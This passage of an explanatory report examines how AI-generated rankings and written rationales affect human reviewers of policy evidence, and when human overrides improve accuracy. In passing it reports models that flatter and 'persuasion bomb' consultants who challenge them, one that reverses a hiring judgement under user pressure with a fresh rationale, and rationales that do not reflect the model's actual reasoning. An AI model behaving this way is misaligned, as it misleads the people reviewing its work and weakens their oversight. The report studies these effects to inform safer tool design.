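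This tests whether experts like AI proposals, not whether an AI tool would rank proposals as experts do. The experts' comments are more useful for re-ranking than the proposals' places in the ranking. They praised DeepSeek-R1 for specific measures and clear targets. For example, it suggested basing pension contributions for low-income delivery riders on 40% to 50% of the standard amount. But they also found its proposals costlier, riskier and likely to meet more resistance than the human ones. A finance ministry could accept all these comments and still rank the human proposals first, because it would give cost more weight.

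The human proposals may also have become less persuasive before the experts saw them. Ke and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to condense the researchers' paragraphs into bullet points, so that the format wouldn't reveal the author. A separate group of experts checked that the meaning was preserved, but an argument can keep its meaning and still be less persuasive as a list.

The closest test to a real ranking decision comes from a university funder, Stanford Impact Labs. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system that compares proposals two at a time. AI agents first write background analyses, including a literature review. Another agent then picks the stronger proposal and explains why. After more than a thousand comparisons, the system ranks the proposals by Elo rating, the method used in chess. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes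 more if it started with the lower rating.

The funder tested this on more than 200 applications from the previous four years. The AI did about as well as generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that eventually received money, although it would have shortlisted slightly different ones. In the current funding round, it produced its rankings and reports in two days for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process.

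The benchmark makes this result hard to judge. The generalist reviewers choose which proposals reach the next stage, so a proposal they rejected would normally have had no chance of funding, and the AI gets no credit for spotting a good one they missed. On the other hand, the test would have been too easy if the AI's literature search could find announcements of past awards, and Stanford Impact Labs doesn't mention a safeguard against this. The test also doesn't show whether the funded projects succeeded. The policy equivalent would be a tool that predicts which schemes ministers choose rather than which schemes work.

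Stanford Impact Labs also gave the AI reports to its decision-makers before they settled the current shortlist. The reports influenced decisions on borderline proposals and included points that reviewers had missed. Using the reports for borderline proposals seems sensible, because ranks near the cut-off are often the least certain and matter the most.

### Good reasons to move a policy

Nesta found that policymakers and analysts want a list of interventions ranked by evidence and impact. A list based only on those two criteria omits other good reasons for preferring one policy to another. A heat pump scheme tested in detached houses may not suit a city of flats. A region may have too few installers. Grants may cost more than the department has, and loans may exclude households that can't pass a credit check.

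None of these is a reason to lower an evidence grade. If a policy is unlawful or unaffordable, the department should remove it and record why. If it is only expensive or awkward to carry out, the department should keep it and record the cost or feasibility in a separate column. The expert also has to check what the impact estimate already includes. If the estimate assumes that only 30% of households will take up the loans, marking the policy down for low take-up would count the same problem twice.

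The information needed for these judgements is often hard to find. *What makes research adoptable at scale?* (Spohn, Linos and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's People Lab, used GPT-4o to code 15,995 research documents from 27 evidence collections and research organisations. Only 14% met the study's standard for credible evidence that a programme works. The researchers called a programme effective for a particular outcome only if it had at least two credible studies and more than half of them showed the desired effect.

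The automated process produced 142 such pairs of programme and outcome. People then checked whether GPT-4o had coded the results correctly, whether the pairs grouped the right studies together, and whether follow-up reports had been counted as independent studies. Only 65 pairs remained after these checks. A department that used the unchecked list would have had more than twice as many "effective" options to rank.

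The researchers also scored how much practical information was available, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything they looked for). The table shows five of their nine categories. The right-hand column pools all the studies of each programme and covers the 142 pairs before the manual check.

| Information about | Average document | Programmes classed as effective |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| What delivery requires | 0.28 | 0.77 |
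| Differences between groups | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Political context | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Legal context | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Pooling the research helps a lot. The researchers included weaker studies when they looked for practical information, and a policy tool should do the same. A ministry report that adds nothing to a theme's evidence score may be the only document that gives the scheme's running cost. Even the pooled research rarely covers legal and political questions, so a department will usually have to ask its own lawyers and officials.

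Spohn and colleagues call the average of all nine categories an "adoptability score", but it measures whether information exists, not whether a programme is easy to adopt. A report explaining in detail why a scheme broke the law would raise the score. The average document scores 0.44, or 0.28 without location and year, which almost every document gives. Experts should use the score to see what they still need to find out, not to rank policies.

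Officials take practical matters into account when they can. In *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 1,713 American local government staff pairs of invented programmes and asked which, if either, they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 details, including cost, effect size and evaluation method. A favourable political context raised the chance of a recommendation by 8.9 percentage points compared with an unfavourable one. Low cost raised it by 5.7 points compared with high cost, and being able to use existing processes raised it by 5.4 points.

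The size of a programme's effect mattered far more than the quality of the evidence. A large effect added 28 points compared with no effect. A randomised experiment added only 2.2 points compared with a focus group, and that difference was not statistically significant. Officials also rated the evidence as more trustworthy when the effect was large, even though nothing else about the evaluation had changed.

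Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and the programmes were imaginary, so the exact figures may not hold for civil servants in Britain. But the pattern suggests that officials who can reorder a list freely could move a policy with a big effect and weak evidence to the top, and sincerely believe that the evidence justifies the move. Setting a minimum evidence grade before anyone moves policies would limit this risk.

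The way a tool presents effects could also influence the order. In the same experiment, programmes with large effects were over 10 percentage points more likely to be recommended when the researchers expressed the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. Nesta's blueprint uses percentage changes, and the 29% fall it gives for a ban on price promotions equals roughly eight percentage points. A tool could show both figures side by side.

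## Do written AI explanations make reviewers trust too much?

Often they do. In most experiments, people who read a written explanation followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and made no better decisions than people who saw only its answer. The clearest exception is a test in which readers could check the AI's reasoning against a short text in front of them. The rationale a tool gives for a grade or ranking could have either effect on a policy team, depending on what it contains.

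### The MIT Solve experiment

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports the most relevant field experiment. It studied the first stage of screening funding proposals at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that supports social entrepreneurs. This stage removes roughly half of the applications before outside judges read the rest. The experiment used 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to a 2024 challenge on health equity, and 228 people made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject them.

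The 72 experts were MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates. The other 156, whom the researchers call community screeners, were mostly business undergraduates. Each person worked in two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, a recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with a written rationale for each criterion. Everyone could read the full proposal and open an AI-written summary of it, so AI was available even in the "human-only" condition.

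A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. If each of the five rationales was about 200 words long, as Lane and colleagues describe, most people could not have read them all in that time, let alone checked them.

MIT Solve's staff regard three of their five criteria as objective: whether the proposal has at least a prototype, addresses the challenge and uses technology. They regard the other two as subjective: whether the application is complete and understandable, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The table shows the share of proposals that screeners passed, calculated from the published effects.

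| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Overall, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had AI help. The recommendations affected decisions in every row, but the rationales made a clear difference only in the last row, for proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds. Unaided screeners passed about three-quarters of these proposals. Screeners who saw both the recommendation and the rationale passed fewer than half, about 12 percentage points fewer than those who saw only the recommendation.

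The effect was similar for experts and non-experts. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts because of their connection with MIT Solve, so these experts may not have known the medicine behind a particular proposal. The subjective result also depends on few proposals, because the published agreement rates imply that GPT-4 rejected only about 17 of the 48 on subjective grounds.

Policy evidence involves both kinds of judgement. Whether a study randomised its participants is a question of fact, like whether a startup has a prototype. Whether a body of evidence is "strong enough to act on" is more like whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time, which is the kind of judgement the rationales influenced most.

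### Did the rationales improve decisions?

In all versions of the paper, adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions. The versions differ on whether screeners with rationales still did better than screeners with no AI help.

In the early version, screeners who saw only recommendations chose better proposals, as rated by outside judges, than either of the other groups. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both AI conditions beat unaided screening but that rationales did not improve quality further. It also reports that rationales may have led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

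The newest version is less favourable to rationales. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, it finds that recommendations alone improve decisions and recommendations with rationales do not. The consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes the benchmark as the judgement of four experts. That is a reasonable standard for screening, but it can't show which proposals would have succeeded. (Press reports also call all 228 screeners experienced, although 113 were undergraduates on a data analytics course.)

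Wright reports that rationales reduced productive overrides, in which a person replaces a wrong AI output with a right one. Screeners were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject when it came with a rationale, so they turned down more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced. The equivalent mistake in policy would be dropping a promising option at the first stage.

The early version includes a finding that seems to show the opposite. Lane and colleagues used mouse clicks to measure how closely people engaged with a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective criteria and gave a rationale, people who clicked more were more likely to override it. A 2.7-fold increase in clicks was associated with about one-third higher odds of passing the proposal, relative to the same increase among unaided screeners.

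Both findings can be true. The click data show who overrode the AI, but not whether they were right to. Screeners who already disagreed may also have clicked to find support for their view, as Lane and colleagues suggest. And a rationale could prompt a few people to investigate while reassuring many others.

Boussioux told the University of Washington's Foster School of Business, in *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but usually agreed with them in the end.

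An explanation can also prompt more overrides without making them more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI system read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A department that measured the quality of its review by counting overrides would have mistaken this increase for an improvement.

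### Why a coherent rationale is persuasive

A language model writes a rationale as it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In the MIT Solve experiment, GPT-4 wrote step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation, then a percentage score for each criterion. The reasoning could influence the score that followed, but Lane and colleagues caution that it does not record how the model reached its decision. Running the same prompt again could produce different scores and reasons.

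The reasons an AI tool gives can be unconnected to its decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI tools for screening job applicants, describes one case where the reasoning changed but the decision stayed the same. In another, a user got the model to change a rejection to a place on the shortlist. The model also reversed its finding on whether the same CV met the job's requirements, and wrote a new explanation to match. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. But an official who asks a tool to reconsider a three-star grade could similarly get four stars and a fluent new rationale, even though nothing about the study has changed.

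People tend to treat a coherent explanation as a sign of accuracy. This works reasonably well with human colleagues, because someone who explains a study clearly has usually read it, but a language model can write just as clearly about a study it has misclassified. The conference version of the MIT Solve paper found that screeners agreed with the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the criteria.

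Consistency among a tool's written explanations can mislead a reader of evidence grades. Suppose a tool wrongly decides at the start that a study was randomised, then explains its ratings of the study's design, sample, delivery and results in four separate paragraphs. All four may repeat that mistake, but because they fit together, they look like four independent reasons to trust the study.

The mere presence of text may make readers more confident. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of household electricity forecasts on five tasks, such as estimating how far off a forecast was. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any task, but they raised reported confidence. Based on a test with uninformative filler text, the researchers attributed this increase to the presence of text rather than its content.

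The readers in that study were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the study is weak evidence about people. It is more relevant to a department that wants a second model to check the first one's grades. Explanations appeared to make the AI readers worse at spotting unreliable forecasts when the input data were unlike the forecasting model's training data. A second model that reads the first model's rationale may not be an independent check.

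### What happens when the AI is wrong

To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. If the explanation only makes people follow the AI more, their accuracy will rise when the AI is right and fall when it is wrong.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online. Some predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, and others whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The AI was right about 70% of the time.

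People who read the neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more than those who saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive version produced a smaller increase. It also slowed people down and may have sounded like a sales pitch. Telling a policy tool to write in a measured tone is therefore unlikely to prevent overreliance.

The explanations did not detectably change accuracy, but the experiment could easily have missed a small change. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following it five percentage points more often in every case would raise accuracy by only two points:

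(0.7 × 5) − (0.3 × 5) = 2

Exploratory results suggest that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Participants learned the correct answer after each decision, which gave them a chance to discover where the AI was weak, but an official who accepts an evidence grade may never find out whether it was wrong.

A study of skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, found larger effects. It involved nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a wrong AI diagnosis reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with a written explanation. When the AI was right, the explanation improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. MIT IMES's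 *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The doctors were much harder to mislead. Their accuracy rose by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7% when an explanation was added, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The explanations helped doctors judge when to be confident in their own answers.

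The doctors resisted, whereas the experts in the MIT Solve study were as easily influenced as anyone else. A likely reason is that a doctor can check an explanation against the photograph, while an MIT Solve judge has nothing similar to check whether a proposal is "good enough". Policy officials probably fall in between. Many could check whether a study had a comparison group, but fewer could tell whether applicants had manipulated an income limit.

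Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose people who could not check an AI's answers. They gave 125 high school graduates science and maths problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them. Those who also read an explanation arguing that the answer was right accepted 66.0%.

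Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that written AI explanations informed people a little, although the paper concludes that they persuade without informing. With explanations, the share of right answers that people accepted rose from 61% to 75%. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from about 53% to 58%, an increase that could easily be chance. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this was highest in the group without explanations, at 47.3% compared with 43.9% in the group with them.

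In both groups, people who could not solve the problems still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They accepted about 47% of the wrong answers when the explanation argued both for and against the answer.

### Skipping explanations and arguing with the AI

A rationale can only help people who read it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes experiments by Alex Chan, an economist at the school. Participants acted as loan officers and chose which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real $10,000 loan. About 80% of participants looked at the AI's risk predictions, but only about 45% looked at the explanations when they had the choice.

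People who earned more if the loan was repaid were more likely to skip the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race or gender. In one version of the experiment, they skipped it about 10 percentage points more often than people with no such incentive. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. People with the incentive seem to have skipped the explanation to avoid learning something uncomfortable about a profitable decision.

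Officials don't earn bonuses on heat pump loans, but if their minister has already announced the scheme, they could have a similar reason not to ask why the evidence got a low grade.

Chan's second experiment shows that people may also fail to realise when an explanation would be useful. Participants considered a borrower the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year employment gap. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate.

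This lowered the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation by 25.6%, even though it should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap was the reason for the label, they now knew the label was probably wrong. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when someone took them through the logic.

Policy experts often have this kind of private knowledge. Suppose a tool gives an evaluation a low grade, and an official knows that the evaluators later traced most of the people who had dropped out. This matters a great deal if the grade was low because of dropout, but very little if the reason was that the study had no comparison group. The official has to read the rationale to find out why the grade was low.

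Reviewers may also face more persuasion when they question an AI's answer. State of AI, an online research digest, describes a field study in which more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model by checking its facts or pointing out inconsistencies. The model restated its original answer more forcefully instead of revising it, and added flattery, authoritative-sounding comparisons and dashboards nobody had requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

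In the hiring audit, by contrast, a model gave way to a user who wanted a different result. In either case, the model's response to a challenge is poor evidence of who is right. A reviewer who disputes a grade will learn more from reading the study's methods section than from arguing further with the tool.

### When explanations help people catch errors

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a test of verbal reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. The students saw ChatGPT-5's answer alone or with one of three additions: the AI's written explanation, an expert's explanation, or the probability the AI gave each option.

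| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI explanations led students to accept more of the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Greater trust alone would have led them to accept more right answers but correct fewer wrong ones. Students outscored the AI's own 60% only when they had these explanations.

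About 16 points of the 24-point gain in accuracy came from students accepting more right answers, and the other 8 came from correcting errors. Even with the explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

The result on corrections is less certain than the result on accuracy. Each group had only 20 students, and all the corrections involved the same four questions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for both outcomes, so one may be a copying mistake.

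Explanations did not help with visual puzzles. In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no type of explanation did significantly better than the answer alone. In a smaller study, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. It barely changed when they saw the explanation, but their confidence increased.

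Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* uses the work of a researcher named Vasconcelos to present the proposal that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. People have a reason to engage with an explanation if checking it takes less effort than doing the task, but if it takes just as much, they may as well accept the answer. In one earlier experiment, checking the AI's summary of a passage and its explanation was as hard as doing the reading comprehension task, and people accepted the AI's answer.

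The table compares this proposal with the experiments so far.

| Experiment | What readers could compare the explanation with | Result of adding it to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | A short written argument | More right answers accepted and more errors corrected |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | Patterns that the text had to put into words | No gain in accuracy |
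| Skin diagnosis, lay people | Features they had no training to recognise | Bigger gains when the AI was right and bigger losses when it was wrong |
| Marusich and colleagues | Personal details that could not settle the outcome | More reliance but no detectable gain in accuracy |
| Lane and colleagues, subjective criteria | A general impression of quality | More rejections |
| Lane and colleagues, objective criteria | Facts in the proposal | Little difference |

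The hypothesis fits most of these results, but it is easy to find a pattern that fits results already known. The last row fits less well, because readers could have checked those rationales against the proposal, yet the rationales made little difference. The timer may explain that. The LSAT result is harder to explain. Students could check the expert explanations against the same text as the AI's, yet the expert explanations helped far less. Students rated the AI's explanations as clearer, so clarity may also matter.

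Cohen and colleagues also note that their two tasks used different models and kinds of explanation, so they can't tell which of these caused the difference. The proposal is plausible enough to guide the design of a policy tool, but nobody has tested it on evidence grades.

### What this means for evidence grades

Suppose a tool gives four stars to a study of 1,800 households just above and just below the income limit for heat pump loans. It could justify the grade in either of these ways, both invented:

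- "This rigorous quasi-experimental study uses a large sample and a credible design, and provides robust evidence that loans increase installations."
- "The study compares households within £2,000 of the income limit (page 9). At follow-up, 12% of eligible households and 30% of ineligible ones did not respond (page 14). The report does not say whether applicants could adjust the income they declared."

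The first rationale could apply to hundreds of studies, and a reviewer can't check much of it beyond the sample size without reading the whole report. The second contains three claims that a reviewer could start checking within minutes, and it gives them a reason to doubt the four stars. If ineligible households that had already bought a heat pump were less likely to answer the survey, the study would overstate the effect of the loans.

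A rationale for a ranking can be specific enough for a reviewer to check. For example, "Loans rank above grants because they score 4 for evidence and grants score 3, with equal scores for impact" lets the reviewer look up the scores and see that the order depends on a single point. The reviewer would have nothing to look up if the rationale were "Loans offer a compelling balance of impact and feasibility."

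A tool can assign the wrong grade even when its facts are accurate, as Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes did when it rated risk of bias. So the reviewer also has to check that the grade follows from the facts, which is easier when the tool uses published rules.

A detailed rationale can also distract reviewers from what it leaves out, such as an outcome the researchers planned to measure but never reported. A reviewer who confirms every claim could reasonably think the review is complete, and so miss the study's most serious flaw.

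It also matters which document the reviewer checks. For the professor's mislabelled overview of loan schemes, the tool's rationale might repeat a phrase from the abstract, and a reviewer who checked the abstract would find that phrase there. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to open the full article and look for a description of how the professor searched for studies.

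## When does a human override improve the result?

Overrides improve an AI tool's results when they correct more errors than they introduce. A more accurate tool leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake, so a reviewer who improves the results of one tool can worsen the results of a better one.

### The condition

Suppose an AI tool is right with probability *a*. Reviewers change its right answers to wrong ones at rate *f* and correct its wrong answers at rate *c*. After review:

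final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that reviewers put right. Review raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers:

(1 − a)c > af

A reviewer who corrects 50% of a tool's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones would improve the result only if the tool is right less than about 91% of the time. This break-even point is *c* ÷ (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers corrected and *f* is the share of right answers spoiled. Policy Atlas's labels were right 76.7% of the time in Nesta's test. At that rate, corrections would add 11.65 percentage points and spoiled answers would subtract 3.84, raising accuracy to 84.5%. If the tool were right 95% of the time, the same reviewer would add 2.5 points and subtract 4.75, lowering accuracy to 92.8%.

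Real reviewers can have a much lower break-even point. In Cohen and colleagues' law-test experiment, students who saw the AI's explanations corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers and rejected 10.8% of its right ones. At those rates, they would improve the results of any AI that was less than about 81% accurate. Students who saw only the answers corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones and rejected 37.5% of the right ones, so their break-even point was 42%. Their overrides lowered the accuracy of an AI that was right 60% of the time.

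A department can find out whether review is helping by counting how many of the reviewers' changes were right and how many replaced a right answer with a wrong one. It doesn't need to know *a*, *f* or *c*. Small counts are weak evidence, though. If 12 out of 20 overrides were right, luck could easily explain the majority.

The formula also treats every answer as either right or wrong. If the correct grade is 2, a reviewer who lowers a 5 to a 3 has improved the grade, but the formula counts both as wrong.

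### When some errors cost more than others

Review that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are more harmful than the ones it adds. Suppose a tool grades 2,000 studies with 95% accuracy, making 100 errors, and one reviewer checks every grade. The reviewer corrects 50 of the errors but makes 95 correct grades wrong, so the number of errors rises to 145.

Suppose that the tool's errors all overrate weak evidence, and that each one leads a department to waste £1 million on a policy that doesn't work. The reviewer's errors all underrate good evidence, and each costs £100,000 in delay. Review then cuts the total cost of errors from £100 million to £59.5 million. In this example, review saves money if each error it corrects would have cost more than 1.9 times as much as each error it adds, with enough left over to cover the reviewer's time.

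The harm done by different errors can also be a reason against human review. Officials in Spohn and colleagues' experiment trusted evidence more when the effect was large. If reviewers' mistakes mostly raise the grades of policies with large reported effects, those may be the more harmful errors.

### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer of evidence grades does.

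The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One of the studies produced both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

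The override formula implies that people in the bird task corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. In the hotel task, people must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which would explain the difference between the tasks.

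Human-AI combinations also did worse in tasks where people chose from fixed options (−0.27) than in tasks where they created something (+0.19, though this gain could be due to chance). The overall figure was −0.23. Assigning an evidence grade is a choice from fixed options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two alone is hard in practice, because somebody has to know which is better. Researchers learn this from their results, but a department that has never tested a tool on its own documents may not know whether to trust the tool or its analysts. Such a department might reasonably prefer a combination that is at least better than the analysts alone.

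The loss is also less certain for the later studies in the analysis. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments in the meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that only 10 told participants the right answers as they went along. When participants saw AI explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination scored 0.31 below the better of the two working alone. With both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above, but that estimate comes from only 24 results and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences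 between the studies could explain the gap. Officials seldom learn whether an evidence grade was right, so the result without feedback is the closer match for their work.

In a newer analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and screen studies and extract results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies tested the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage and warn that the agents may have misread studies, so this analysis is itself an AI evidence synthesis with light human review. Its results agree in direction with those of the earlier analysis, which was done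 by hand on an almost entirely different set of studies.

### When a person knows something the tool doesn't

The best reason to override a tool is a relevant fact that it lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

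The equivalent in policy might be an official who helped run a heat pump loan scheme and knows that applicants could adjust their declared income. The four-star study of households around the income limit doesn't mention this, so the tool could not have found it by reading more carefully.

The condition for a whole review also works as a test of a single reason. It can be rearranged as:

c ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

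Here *c* is how often the reviewer would come across that kind of fact when the grade is wrong, and *f* is how often when it is right. For a tool that is 76.7% accurate, the fact has to be at least 3.3 times as common among wrong grades as among right ones. For a tool that is 95% accurate, it has to be 19 times as common. (This assumes that the reviewer then chooses the right grade.)

The fact that applicants manipulated the income limit probably passes both tests, because it undermines the comparison on which the four stars depend. The fact that a consultancy carried out the evaluation probably fails both, because consultancies produce many sound evaluations and a reviewer who marked them all down would make many correct grades wrong. The fact also has to be one the tool has not already factored in, or the same problem counts twice.

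A broken leg is rare, easy to confirm and nearly decisive. Most reasons for disagreeing with a tool are weaker than that.

### Recruiters who overrode their tool

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment that shows how often professionals' overrides were right. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from data on people who had taken a maths test, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three tools, and he told those with a tool how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

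| Tool | Recruiters' accuracy | Decisions that followed the tool | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | – | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 85% | 19 |

These figures come from adding the published effects to the results for recruiters without a tool. Recruiters overrode about 15% of the near-perfect tool's recommendations, and almost all of those overrides were wrong.

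With the 85%-accurate tool, recruiters overrode 26% of its answers and lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Because each decision was a yes or a no, this implies that only about 30% of the overrides were right. The recruiters corrected roughly half of the tool's errors but replaced about a fifth of its right answers with wrong ones. These estimates are rough. The same calculation for the 75%-accurate tool implies that recruiters caught about 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe because they were right 72% of the time on their own.

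Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that the firm should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one, since they would have been 85% accurate if they had always followed the tool. He has a good case for this task. But the recruiters saw only part of each applicant's background and had no outside knowledge of the person, so they had no decisive information that the tool lacked. An analyst who can open the full evaluation, or call the team that wrote it, has more to contribute.

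Experience made the recruiters more independent of the tool. The near-perfect tool raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 17 points and that of more experienced ones by 11. The 75% tool raised the accuracy of experienced recruiters by 3 points and barely changed that of the others. A senior expert may likewise review a weak tool well but a strong one poorly.

Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and follow bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the advice was wrong. Accuracy on those cases is the correction rate *c*. At these rates, radiologists would improve a 95% accurate tool only if they spoiled fewer than about 1% to 2.4% of its right answers.

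### Why checking fades as tools improve

Dell'Acqua's experiment offers only weak evidence for its better-known claim, that recruiters did better with the worse tool. The gap in interview decisions was about one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). It reached borderline significance only on a ten-point scale that took recruiters' confidence into account. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results clear and striking without mentioning this weakness. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the instructions described the two tools in nearly the same words.

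The difference in effort is much clearer. Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on each application with the 75% tool and 19 seconds with the 85% tool, although they did not click on significantly more of the applicants' details when using the 75% tool.

Dell'Acqua's model explains why reviewers might reasonably do this. A reviewer who makes the effort to check is sure to find the right answer. Suppose a right answer is worth ten times that effort to the reviewer. The reviewer will then check only if there is more than a 10% chance that the tool is wrong. If the tool's answer is 85% likely to be right, the reviewer checks it and the final answer is right. If a better tool's answer is 95% likely to be right, the reviewer accepts it unchecked, so the better tool lowers the accuracy of the final answers from 100% to 95%.

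The reviewer has not made a mistake, because a 5% risk is cheaper than the effort of removing it. But the reviewer pays for the effort and the department pays for most of the errors, so the department might well want a check that the reviewer would rather skip. (In reality, effort makes a right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Dell'Acqua says this would change the shape of the result but leave the basic conflict in place.)

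Paying people to stay alert gets more expensive as the tool improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose it takes £5 worth of effort to check a grade, each check catches half of the errors, and the department pays a bonus for every final grade that is right. Checking raises the chance of a bonus by only half the tool's error rate, so the bonus has to be at least:

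£5 ÷ (0.5 × error rate)

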